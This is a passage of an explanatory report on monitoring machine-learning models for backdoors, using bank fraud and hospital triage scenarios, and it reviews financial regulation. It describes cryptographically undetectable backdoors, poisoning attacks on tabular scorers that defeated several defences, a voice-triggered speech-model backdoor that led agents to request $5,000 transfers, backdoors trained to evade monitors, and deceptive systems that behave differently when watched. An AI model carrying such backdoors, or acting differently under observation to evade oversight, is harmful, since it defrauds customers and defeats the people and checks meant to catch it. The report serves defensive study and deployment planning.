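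Grouping alarms by account and by pattern makes a flood of them much easier to handle, because an analyst can dismiss 1,000 similar alarms together after examining a sample. The sample should be random, since the attacker may have hidden a real theft among the decoys. The bank should not set the model to shut down automatically after a certain number of alarms, because anyone who can produce alarms could then turn off its fraud detection.

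### Logs, staff and responsibility

These procedures assume that the organisation has usable logs, trained people and clearly divided duties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. The result is a list of reported difficulties, so it can't show how common each one is.

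Security was more prominent in the papers than in the participants' comments. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as the only obstacle specific to security monitoring. A deceptive system acts differently when it detects that someone is watching. A backdoored model can pass tests without detecting this.

Participants found it difficult to keep logs when a system runs across many machines. At the bank, one service may prepare the payment's features, another may run the scorer and a third the monitor. If their logs do not share a case number and a clock, an analyst may be unable to work out which input the model received, and so be unable to replay the case. The reviewed papers add that nobody can record the state of every part of a large distributed system at the same instant.

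Staffing is another constraint. Participants said it was hard to hire experts and train existing employees, and one warned that organisations without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. The review also includes concerns that people cannot keep up with live monitoring as systems grow, and that security teams may not know how to recognise an attack on an AI system. The cost may lead some organisations to avoid monitoring altogether. One participant said that customers have to support the idea first, or they have no incentive to pay for the extra feature.

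The NIST study leaves open who should do the monitoring. Developers, hosting companies and providers each have only part of the necessary information, and a developer may not know how customers use a model unless the customers report back. NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the study, also includes the question of how to reduce the burden on the end user or customer. For a sealed triage product, the vendor can read the activations and repair the model, while the hospital has the films and the later diagnoses. Their contract should specify who may withhold an output, who keeps the logs and for how long, and who can order a rollback outside working hours.

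## What theory says can and cannot be detected

A measured detection rate applies only to the attacks tested, and a better detection method might still catch the backdoors that a bank's current monitor misses. Theorems can cover whole classes of attack, including attacks that nobody has built yet, but they hold only when the attacker, the defender and the model match the proof's assumptions.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

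*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The firm can sell this service to applicants.

A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient test runs in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved but much of modern cryptography depends on.

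For a tester with black-box access, the result covers any classifier and needs only the basic assumption behind digital signatures. The firm adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the component overrides the model and returns the firm's chosen answer. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the firm can produce one, so a tester has practically no chance of hitting a valid one. Even a tester who can read the whole model can't find an input on which it differs from the original. That tester might still notice the signature checker and conclude that the model has a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker.

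With white-box access, the tester also sees every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out, the training data. In this setting, the 2022 proof covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

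This is far from a proof about fraud scorers or large language models. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out a weakness in one of the two white-box constructions. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the firm's own, so the firm gains little from the backdoor even though it is undetectable.

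Their own construction works for deep networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. It requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The key lets its owner make large changes to an input with little effect on the output, rather than force a chosen answer.

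*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (both May 2026) extend the 2022 approach towards pretrained image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the signature version also works on image classifiers, though checking signatures adds considerable computation.

The black-box result matters most for the hospital, because it cannot inspect the model inside its triage product, and no practical number of test films would reveal this kind of backdoor.

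### What changes when the triggered input arrives

Someone who tests a model before use has to find a trigger among all possible inputs. A runtime monitor has an easier task, because the attacker delivers the trigger to it.

The signature backdoor shows how large the difference can be. If the bank has the weights and has recognised the signature checker inside its model, it still can't produce a triggered input. But it can run the checker on every payment and flag those with a valid signature, which would catch every triggered payment with practically no false alarms.

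The hospital can't read the checker, but it could add a little random noise to each film and see whether the answer changes, since even a tiny alteration invalidates an ordinary signature. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that averages the model's answers over several noisy copies of an input. This defence needs few extra runs, but it protects only against triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger alterations, or use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The defence does little against the bank's thief, because one merchant category is not a slightly altered version of another.

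### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn runtime detection into a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean model $f$ and the distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model $f^*$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
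4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the model it receives, draw more inputs from the distribution, and label them with that model. In the fraud example, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000.

The trigger has to be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the clean model. Otherwise the attacker could start with a clean model that has an odd exception at $x^*$ and "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender could only guess which model was backdoored, because the two would look the same. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so a bank cannot count on everything the positive results below guarantee.

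How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, written $d$. This is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For models that flag every payment above some amount, $d$ is 1, because they can flag or pass any single payment but can't flag the smaller of two payments and pass the larger. For models that add up 50 weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off, $d$ is 51.

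If computing time is no object, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee, $P$, satisfies

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-15d\varepsilon\right)\;\le\;P\;\le\;\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

The winning strategy is to train a new model on the suspect model's answers. At the bank, the defender would label about 20,000 random payments with the suspect model, train a new model on them, and compare the two models' answers on the payment in question. The sample has at most a one in five chance of including a payment that the backdoor affects, so the new model usually doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Haselhorst and colleagues' scanner similarly trains a clean model to imitate a suspect one on ordinary prompts.

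For the model with 50 weighted features, the formula guarantees that the defender wins at least 99.2% of the time. This figure overstates how well the defense would work in practice, because half the inputs in the game are triggers. The proof guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.5%, which would allow some 5,000 false alarms a day at the bank.

Once $d$ exceeds about 100,000, however, there is some attacker against whom no defender can do better than random guessing at this value of $\varepsilon$. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so large networks far exceed this threshold. But the attacker in this part of the proof also chooses an artificial distribution of inputs, and detection may be easier with real payments.

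#### When computing time is limited

The general strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. They also prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing when the models are circuits built from simple logic gates, which can carry out any efficient computation. This holds even if the defender has the whole model and the triggered input.

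That proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The clean model in the proof is also a scrambled program, and its answers look random. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a model. Bogdanov and colleagues say that other backdoors using this kind of obfuscation are far from practical. A defender who had the original key from which the attacker built the model could easily find the trigger, which gives deployers another reason to ask for records of how a model was made.

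### Decision trees and the models banks use

A single decision tree can be monitored with a test that takes no longer than running the tree once. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. The test counts the different features on the path to the leaf and raises an alarm if there are too many.

The proof assumes that every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely. Each new question then halves the share of inputs that remain, so a leaf at depth 17 receives about one input in 130,000. The trigger reaches one leaf in the clean tree and another in the backdoored tree. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and the attacker may change only a tiny share of answers, so at least one of the two leaves must be deep. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the clean tree, so the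 deep leaf is probably the one in the backdoored tree.

If the tree has $s$ leaves and the defender accepts an error probability of $\delta$, the test raises an alarm when

$$2^{-\text{depth}}\le\frac{\delta}{s},\qquad\text{provided that}\quad\varepsilon<\frac{\delta^2}{s^2}$$

With 1,000 leaves and $\delta$ at 1%, the monitor raises an alarm at depth 17 or more. But the guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one in ten billion, so it does not cover the bank's backdoor, which affects one payment in 100,000.

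Real payments don't have equally likely features either, so the bank could replace depth with the share of past payments that reached the same leaf. The limit on false alarms would still hold, because at most $s$ leaves can each receive a share of $\delta/s$ or less. But the bank would lose the guarantee of catching the trigger, because that half of the proof needs features that vary independently.

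Most tree-based fraud models add up the results of hundreds of trees, so a backdoor can be spread across several of them. Suppose the bank stops payments that score above zero, and a certain theft would otherwise score 1.5. One tree subtracts 1 for the merchant category, and another subtracts 1 for an amount ending in .37. About one payment in 500 reaches the first leaf and one in 100 reaches the second, so neither looks odd, but together they lower the score to -0.5 and let the theft through. Christiano and colleagues give a similar warning about logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight.

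Checking combinations of leaves doesn't solve this, because with hundreds of trees nearly every payment reaches a combination that no other payment has reached. The bank could try to merge the trees into one, but *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. The paper's own method succeeded on several datasets of practical interest, but even a successful merge could produce a tree with so many leaves that the guarantee would be worthless.

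Other questions about tree ensembles are hard too. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) shows that finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete in general. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves a similar hardness result for counting the ways of filling in missing features that lead to a given answer. These are worst-case results, and the ensembles that banks train may be easier to analyze. But banks probably use ensembles, and the single-tree theorem gives no guarantee for those.

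### Removing the effect without finding the backdoor

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender might do better to make them harmless without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The paper proves that the approach can work for some kinds of prediction task.

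Their simplest case is a task where the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To score a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender does the following:

1. Pick two random inputs on a straight line with $x^*$, using a sampling rule that makes each of them, taken alone, a typical random input.
2. Ask the suspect model to score both.
3. Extend the line through the two scores back to $x^*$.
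4. Repeat several times and take the median.

If the two inputs lie 3 and 5 units from $x^*$ and score 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate for $x^*$ is 0.3. The model never scores $x^*$ itself, so the backdoor's behavior there can't affect the estimate. Averaging over noisy copies of $x^*$ lacks this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near $x^*$.

The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of model runs does not depend on the number of features. However, the random inputs are usually far from $x^*$, so small errors in their scores become larger errors in the answer. With 50 features, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 only if the model is within 0.0001 of the truth on most inputs. The errors grow much faster for tasks that follow a higher-degree polynomial.

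Another method in the same paper produces a whole clean model for tasks that follow a shallow decision tree. It needs labelled examples as well as access to the suspect model. With 64 yes-or-no features and a true decision tree six questions deep, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on fewer than about one input in 147,000, and no real fraud scorer is likely to be that accurate.

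Both methods also assume that every possible input is equally likely. Almost all images drawn this way look nothing like a chest X-ray, so the triage model's answers on them would be meaningless. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without some assumption of this kind, cleaning a model can't in general take less work than training a new one. A bank whose fraud problem really were linear could retrain its model instead, because learning a linear rule takes few examples.

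In the 2024 paper, the attacker chooses the input but not the task or the distribution. This fits the thief in the bank example better than the game with a random trigger does. The paper's guarantee is weaker in another respect, because the cleaned answer need not be correct, only practically the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

### Whether real backdoors are built this way

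Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work without some assumption about the attacker, unless there are very few possible inputs. Such a proof requires only one attack that defeats every defender, and they note that detection can still succeed in specific settings, as it has in many experiments. A vendor who claims a monitor works against any backdoor is therefore promising too much, but a monitor that catches common attacks may still be worth running.

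*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on real attacks. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. If training on poisoned examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with a similar number of labelled examples can learn the trigger by running the same training procedure. Such attackers therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

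Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on a single number in a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered lists, the backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

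The defender, however, needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. If the attacker used 300 examples, a bank that confirms ten thefts a day would need a month to collect the same number. Kaneko also obtained examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing method for reconstructing triggers. This method worked for triggers made of up to eight strings that must all appear together, but usually failed with ten.

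The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of poisoning. The thief's small purchases are correctly labeled, so the trigger enters the model through the choice of inputs rather than through wrong labels. Nothing suggests that this makes the thief's simple trigger cryptographically hard to find, but Kaneko's proof doesn't rule that out.

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something other than poisoned labels, such as direct changes to the weights or control of the random numbers used in training. An outsider who slips examples into a dataset has neither kind of access, but the firm that trains a model and anyone who publishes a finished checkpoint have both. Attackers with this access can also beat some detectors without cryptography, since backdoors trained to evade a particular monitor have already defeated several of those described earlier.

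A dishonest supplier could also protect a backdoor against later training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and that ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning does not change. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that the training had no effect, but a hospital with a sealed product could not fine-tune it and so would miss this sign.

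## What banks must do and what their systems allow

Banks use models to screen payments, decide on loans, flag possible money laundering and, increasingly, run assistants that talk to customers or act for them. An attacker would want something different from each of these models, and the time available for a monitoring check ranges from milliseconds to weeks.

### How long each decision can take

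Card payments allow the least time. In the fraud example, about 100 of the 300 milliseconds remain for a monitor and its fallback. Instant transfers allow more. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation gives a bank ten seconds from receiving an order in euros to get the money to the payee's account, which would be enough for a one-second test but not a 12-second one.

Loan decisions can take longer. Under a US rule called Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. That leaves time even for a test that takes several minutes, unless the lender has promised an instant answer.

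Anti-money-laundering models flag unusual accounts for staff to investigate. US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they detect it, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. A monitor can't rely on having this time to catch a backdoor, which would suppress the alert. The reporting period starts only when the bank notices something, so without an alert it may never start.

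An assistant that prepares a transfer can wait for a check to run or for the customer to confirm, because the ten-second limit starts only when the bank receives the order.

### Backdoors in tables of customer data

Most published backdoor experiments use images or text, whereas a fraud scorer reads rows of payment and customer data. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested a data-poisoning attack on five public tables. One contains 284,807 card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and another has 11,162 records from a bank's marketing campaign. They trained three kinds of neural network and XGBoost on each table. XGBoost adds up the results of many decision trees, as many fraud models do.

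Poisoning 1% of the training records gave an attack success rate above 90% in most cases and hardly changed accuracy on clean records. On the card data, XGBoost labelled 99.9% of triggered payments as fraud. With 2% poisoned, the attack also worked 97% to 100% of the time on models built with Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning. The card data did not require a sophisticated trigger, since an older attack with random trigger values did about as well.

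A thief wants the opposite result, a stolen payment that the model labels legitimate. The reported success rate in that direction is also about 99.9%, but it is weak evidence. Tajalli and colleagues count every triggered input that receives the attacker's label as a success, and about 99.8% of the payments in this table were already legitimate. Unless the test left those out, a model with no backdoor would have scored almost the same. The marketing data gives a better test because its two classes are nearly equal in size. With 1% of those records poisoned, the attack's success rates against XGBoost were 94% in one direction and 95% in the other.

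The attacker in the experiments also had more power than the thief in the fraud example, who can only make purchases. The attacker could read the training data, alter records and change their labels, which a dishonest data supplier or employee might manage. If the bank trains on 60 days of payments, 1% of them is 600,000, far more than the few hundred purchases the thief makes. The publishers of the card data also replaced most of the original fields with statistical mixtures of them to protect customers' privacy. It is unclear whether anyone could produce a trigger in those mixtures by making a real purchase.

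Tajalli and colleagues then tested several defences, most of which failed:

- **Spectral Signatures**, which looks for statistical traces of poison in the training records, failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers told it what share of the records was poisoned.
- **Neural Cleanse**, which tries to reconstruct a trigger, raised no alarm on any of 15 backdoored networks. **Beatrix**, which looks for unusual correlations among activations, also missed all 15.
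- **Isolation Forest**, a common outlier detector, found none of the 520 poisoned records in a table of census data. Another detector, DBSCAN, found 94 of them but also flagged more than half of the clean records.
- **Fine-Pruning**, which removes neurons and then retrains the network briefly, had mixed results. On the card data it cut the attack success rate to 0.15% in one network but left it at 91% in another.

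Retraining after a simulated drift in the data also had mixed results. The attack success rate fell to 19% and 24% on two tables for one kind of network, but stayed at 99% and 92% for another. Tajalli and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining to weaken a trigger. At the bank, however, the new training data could include the thief's purchases.

These results provide little evidence about live monitoring, because each defence examined either the training data or the whole model, and none checked payments one by one as they arrived. Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and Fine-Pruning also need a neural network, so the tests of those three do not apply to XGBoost. No one has yet tested whether a second model or a search of confirmed frauds would catch the attack.

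### A customer's voice as the trigger

A backdoor can also affect payments through an assistant. *You Are the Trigger*, a paper from Imperial College London, describes speech models fine-tuned to react to one person's voice. Whenever that person spoke, the model was meant to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript. An ordinary language-model agent then read the transcript and decided what to do. The attacker did not need to join the call or play a sound, because the target's normal speech was the trigger.

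The target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers trained the models on two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice. They then tested the models on 190 real recordings of Dench that they had kept out of training, and on 80 recordings of other people.

| Speech model | Added the request for the target | Added it for other speakers | Agent then made the transfer |
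|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 1.7% | 47.9% to 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.3% | 48.9% to 94.8% |

The last column gives the range across four agents, counting only transcripts that contained the request. Across all transcripts, the target's speech would lead to a transfer roughly 45% to 77% of the time with Whisper and 38% to 73% with Qwen. The figures in the paper's abstract, 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for the transfer, do not match its detailed results. The agents were GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and three Claude models, and newer agents may be harder or easier to fool.

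A bank would probably notice this backdoor if many customers used the assistant. At a false-positive rate of 1.7%, 10,000 recordings a day from other customers would produce 170 transfer requests that nobody had made. The estimate is rough because the rate is based on only one or two false positives in 80 recordings.

Telephone lines may also weaken the attack. In a related test, where the model had to replace the target's words with a fixed phrase, limiting the sound to telephone frequencies cut the success rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, though results varied widely between training runs. Further training on clean speech nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper. In Qwen, training on one clean dataset lowered the average success rate for two other target speakers only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

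The trigger leaves no trace in the transcript, but the added request appears there. The bank could transcribe the recording again with an independently trained model and look for sentences that appear in only one version. More simply, it could make customers use its app to confirm every transfer to a new payee, which would stop the requested transfer even if no one detected the backdoor.

### US guidance on model risk

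In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of using models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same new guidance.

The agencies describe three checks relevant to a fraud scorer. Validation, generally done before first use, assesses whether the model works as intended and what its limits are. Outcomes analysis compares the model's answers with what happened later. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change.

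A bank could use all three to look for a backdoor. Outcomes analysis can include a search for patterns among missed frauds. The agencies also mention comparing a model with others, and considering the combined risk when several models rely on the same data. That combined risk matters if the bank trained two scorers on the thief's purchases. But nothing in the guidance would lead staff to look for a hidden trigger, and tracking overall accuracy would not reveal one.

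The guidance has three important limits:

- **It creates no enforceable standards.** A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.
- **It is aimed at large banks.** The agencies expect it to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. According to the OCC (2026), only 54 of the 961 banks in the federal banking system have more than $10 billion, so at least 94% of them are below the $30 billion line.
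- **It excludes generative and agentic AI.** The fraud scorer is in scope, but an assistant built on a language model is not. The agencies leave it to each bank's own risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

Models from vendors are in scope. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data and to monitor its results. If the vendor withholds its training data, the bank has to find another way to understand it.

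### Between model risk and cybersecurity

SR 26-2 contains nothing about attackers, tampering or poisoned data. Banks usually leave these threats to their cybersecurity staff, who look for intruders, malicious programs and stolen information.

The security team would find nothing wrong with the thief's small purchases, since they involve no break-in and no altered file, and the model-risk team would see normal accuracy. Both teams could do their jobs properly and miss the backdoor. They could also miss one in a downloaded checkpoint if security staff only scan it for malicious code and model-risk staff only test it on clean inputs. They are less likely to miss a backdoor when an intruder replaces the model file, because that is plainly a security breach.

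Little of what US regulators have done since April closes this gap for the fraud scorer. The OCC bulletin announcing the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), mentioned a planned request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the OCC and FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks. If each of the ten daily thefts costs $2,000, the bank loses $7.3 million a year. That is about 0.02% of the assets of a $30 billion bank, so an examiner might reasonably consider the loss immaterial.

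State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may reach banks that SR 26-2 does not. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described a wider effort by banking regulators to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

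The OCC (2026) framework for bank examiners, issued on November 4, is the closest match to backdoor monitoring. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists measures that banks may take. Their cybersecurity controls may cover the integrity of data and models. Banks may monitor systems in real time and track rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. For riskier uses, they may also test how they would detect a failure, suspend the system and switch to a fallback.

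These measures would suit a bank that wanted to monitor for backdoors, but the OCC says that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems and that the model-risk principles from April apply to other models. The guidance for the assistant therefore combines security with performance monitoring, while the fraud scorer remains mainly under guidance that does not mention attackers. The framework also sets no enforceable standards.

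### When a bank has to report an incident

Reporting duties are stricter than the guidance on models, but they depend on how much harm an incident does. The US, the EU and Singapore set these deadlines:

| Rule | What a bank must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US incident notification rule | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened |
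| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
| Singapore's technology-risk rules | An incident with severe and widespread effects on operations, or a material effect on customers | 1 hour after discovery; a report on the cause within 14 days |

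The thief's backdoor would probably not meet the US test, because ten thefts among a million payments do not disrupt the bank's operations and the fraud scorer keeps running normally. The same rule would probably not require a vendor to tell the bank either. Vendors must notify their bank customers of incidents that disrupt or degrade a service for four hours or more, and a backdoored scoring service can keep answering every query on time.

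The result could be different under DORA. An incident that affects a critical service counts as major if it passes two of several thresholds, which include losses above €100,000 and a duration of more than 24 hours. An EU bank that lost €2,000 to each of ten thefts a day would reach €100,000 in five days, well past the 24-hour limit. The bank might argue that a poisoned model is not a security incident because nobody entered its systems without permission. If it accepts that the model's integrity was compromised, it would probably have to report the incident.

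In each case, the deadline depends on what the bank knows. A monitor that finds the trigger sooner also starts the reporting period sooner, before the analysts have established how the trigger got into the model.

### What DORA requires before an incident

DORA has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike SR 26-2, it is binding law. It covers technology in general and does not exclude language models or agents.

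Article 10 requires firms to detect anomalous activity promptly, using several layers of control, thresholds that trigger an alert and a response, and regular tests of the detection system. A backdoor monitor would fit this description well. But the article does not mention machine-learning models, so a bank could try to comply by monitoring only its networks and user accounts.

DORA also gives banks more leverage over vendors. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The vendor must also help when an incident affects its service. An EU bank can use these rights to request a signed hash, a list of data sources or the results of a backdoor scan. The right to audit does not guarantee that the vendor will hand over the model's weights, so the bank should settle that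 in the contract.

### The AI Act and its exemption for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about this kind of attack. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. The other duties that matter for backdoors fall partly on the provider and partly on the deployer:

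- **Logging.** Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Monitoring.** Under Article 72, the provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, the deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about risks.
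- **Incidents.** Under Article 73, the provider has to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A bank that builds a high-risk system for itself is both its provider and its deployer. Banks can meet some of these duties through the governance and record-keeping that financial law already requires. If other EU rules already require equivalent incident reports, the AI Act requires reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A backdoor that approved bad loans might therefore require a report only under DORA, while one that rejected applicants from a particular ethnic group could require reports under both laws.

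The Act classifies models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's loan model would therefore have to meet the requirement on poisoning, but its fraud scorer would not. An attacker who profits from undetected theft has at least as much reason to target the fraud scorer as the loan model.

The duties for credit scoring are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is August 2, 2028.

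Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for loans. A borrower who got a loan through a backdoor might make payments for a year before defaulting, and by then the bank might have deleted the record of the model's input.

### The UK and Singapore

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's main statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and it does not exclude generative AI. The regulator expects independent validation, regular performance monitoring and similar care with vendors' models. It also expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the whole model-risk framework. That manager could bring the security and model-risk teams together, though SS1/23 does not specifically call for a search for backdoors.

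The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed broader guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls from development through use, including to third-party systems. The guidelines would therefore cover a small Singapore bank with a language-model assistant, while SR 26-2 would exclude a similar US bank because of both its size and the type of model.

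### What the bank can run on its own fraud scorer

None of these rules specifies which backdoor monitor a bank should use. Which monitors a bank can run depends on who holds the model. The comparison below assumes that the scorer consists of decision trees and a vendor's version returns a score for each payment.

| Check | The bank's own scorer | A vendor's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | At every load | Only if the vendor signs and reports it |
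| Search for combinations that a new version scores much lower | Before every update | Only if the vendor allows bulk tests and keeps the old version available |
| Check for rarely used leaves | During each payment, though without a guarantee for many trees | No |
| Comparison with a second scorer | During each payment | During each payment |
| Changing one feature and scoring again | Yes | Yes, within the vendor's limits |
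| Counts of inputs and scores over time | Yes | Yes |
| Search for patterns among confirmed frauds | Yes | Yes |
| Replay through an earlier version | Yes, if the bank kept it | Only with the vendor's help |
| Monitoring of activations | No, because decision trees have none | No |

A second model trained on payments from before the attack is probably the best check the bank can run on its own scorer before a payment goes through. The bank would need a strict cut-off to keep false alarms manageable, so it would miss some thefts.

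Banks can run the search of confirmed frauds each night and the search across merchant categories and penny amounts before each update. Their security teams should also protect the training data.

#### When a vendor supplies the scorer

The bank can still run more than half of these checks on a vendor's scorer, but some would be expensive. If the vendor charged one cent per query, scoring 50 million artificial payments would cost $500,000. Using 20 past frauds instead of 1,000 would cut the cost to $10,000. That should be enough to detect a strong trigger, because such a trigger would lower the score of nearly every fraud it was added to. Without the old version for comparison, the bank would have to look for combinations that the current model scores much lower than similar ones.

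Detection is also harder when banks share a model. If the vendor trains one scorer on payments from ten banks, the thief could make the small purchases at one bank and steal from customers of the other nine, whose records would contain no sign of the poisoning. If the ten daily thefts were spread evenly across all ten banks, each bank would see about one a day and take ten times as long to collect the same number of examples. The vendor could search the confirmed frauds from all ten banks together, if the banks report them.

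Before signing a contract, a bank should ask for a score rather than only a decision, notice before every model change, a signed hash, an account for test queries, and access to the previous version for as long as disputes usually take to arrive. It should also ask the vendor to report a suspected backdoor even if the service never stopped working. A large bank may get all of this, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. According to the OCC, US regulators examine some of the services that outside firms provide to banks, but these examinations do not give the bank access to the model.

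The choice of supplier matters less for an assistant that can move money, because the bank controls the payment system that receives the assistant's orders. The bank can apply its rules on amounts, payees and confirmation there, whoever runs the model.

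## What hospitals and device makers must do and what their systems allow

The hospital can't inspect its X-ray triage product, but unlike the bank, it has a human check on every case. A radiologist reads every film whatever the model's answer, so the backdoor can delay a diagnosis but can't replace the radiologist's reading. Other medical software gets less human checking. A busy doctor may not compare a note drafted by a language model with what the patient said before signing it, and a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug may not ask anyone else.

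### False facts in medical language models

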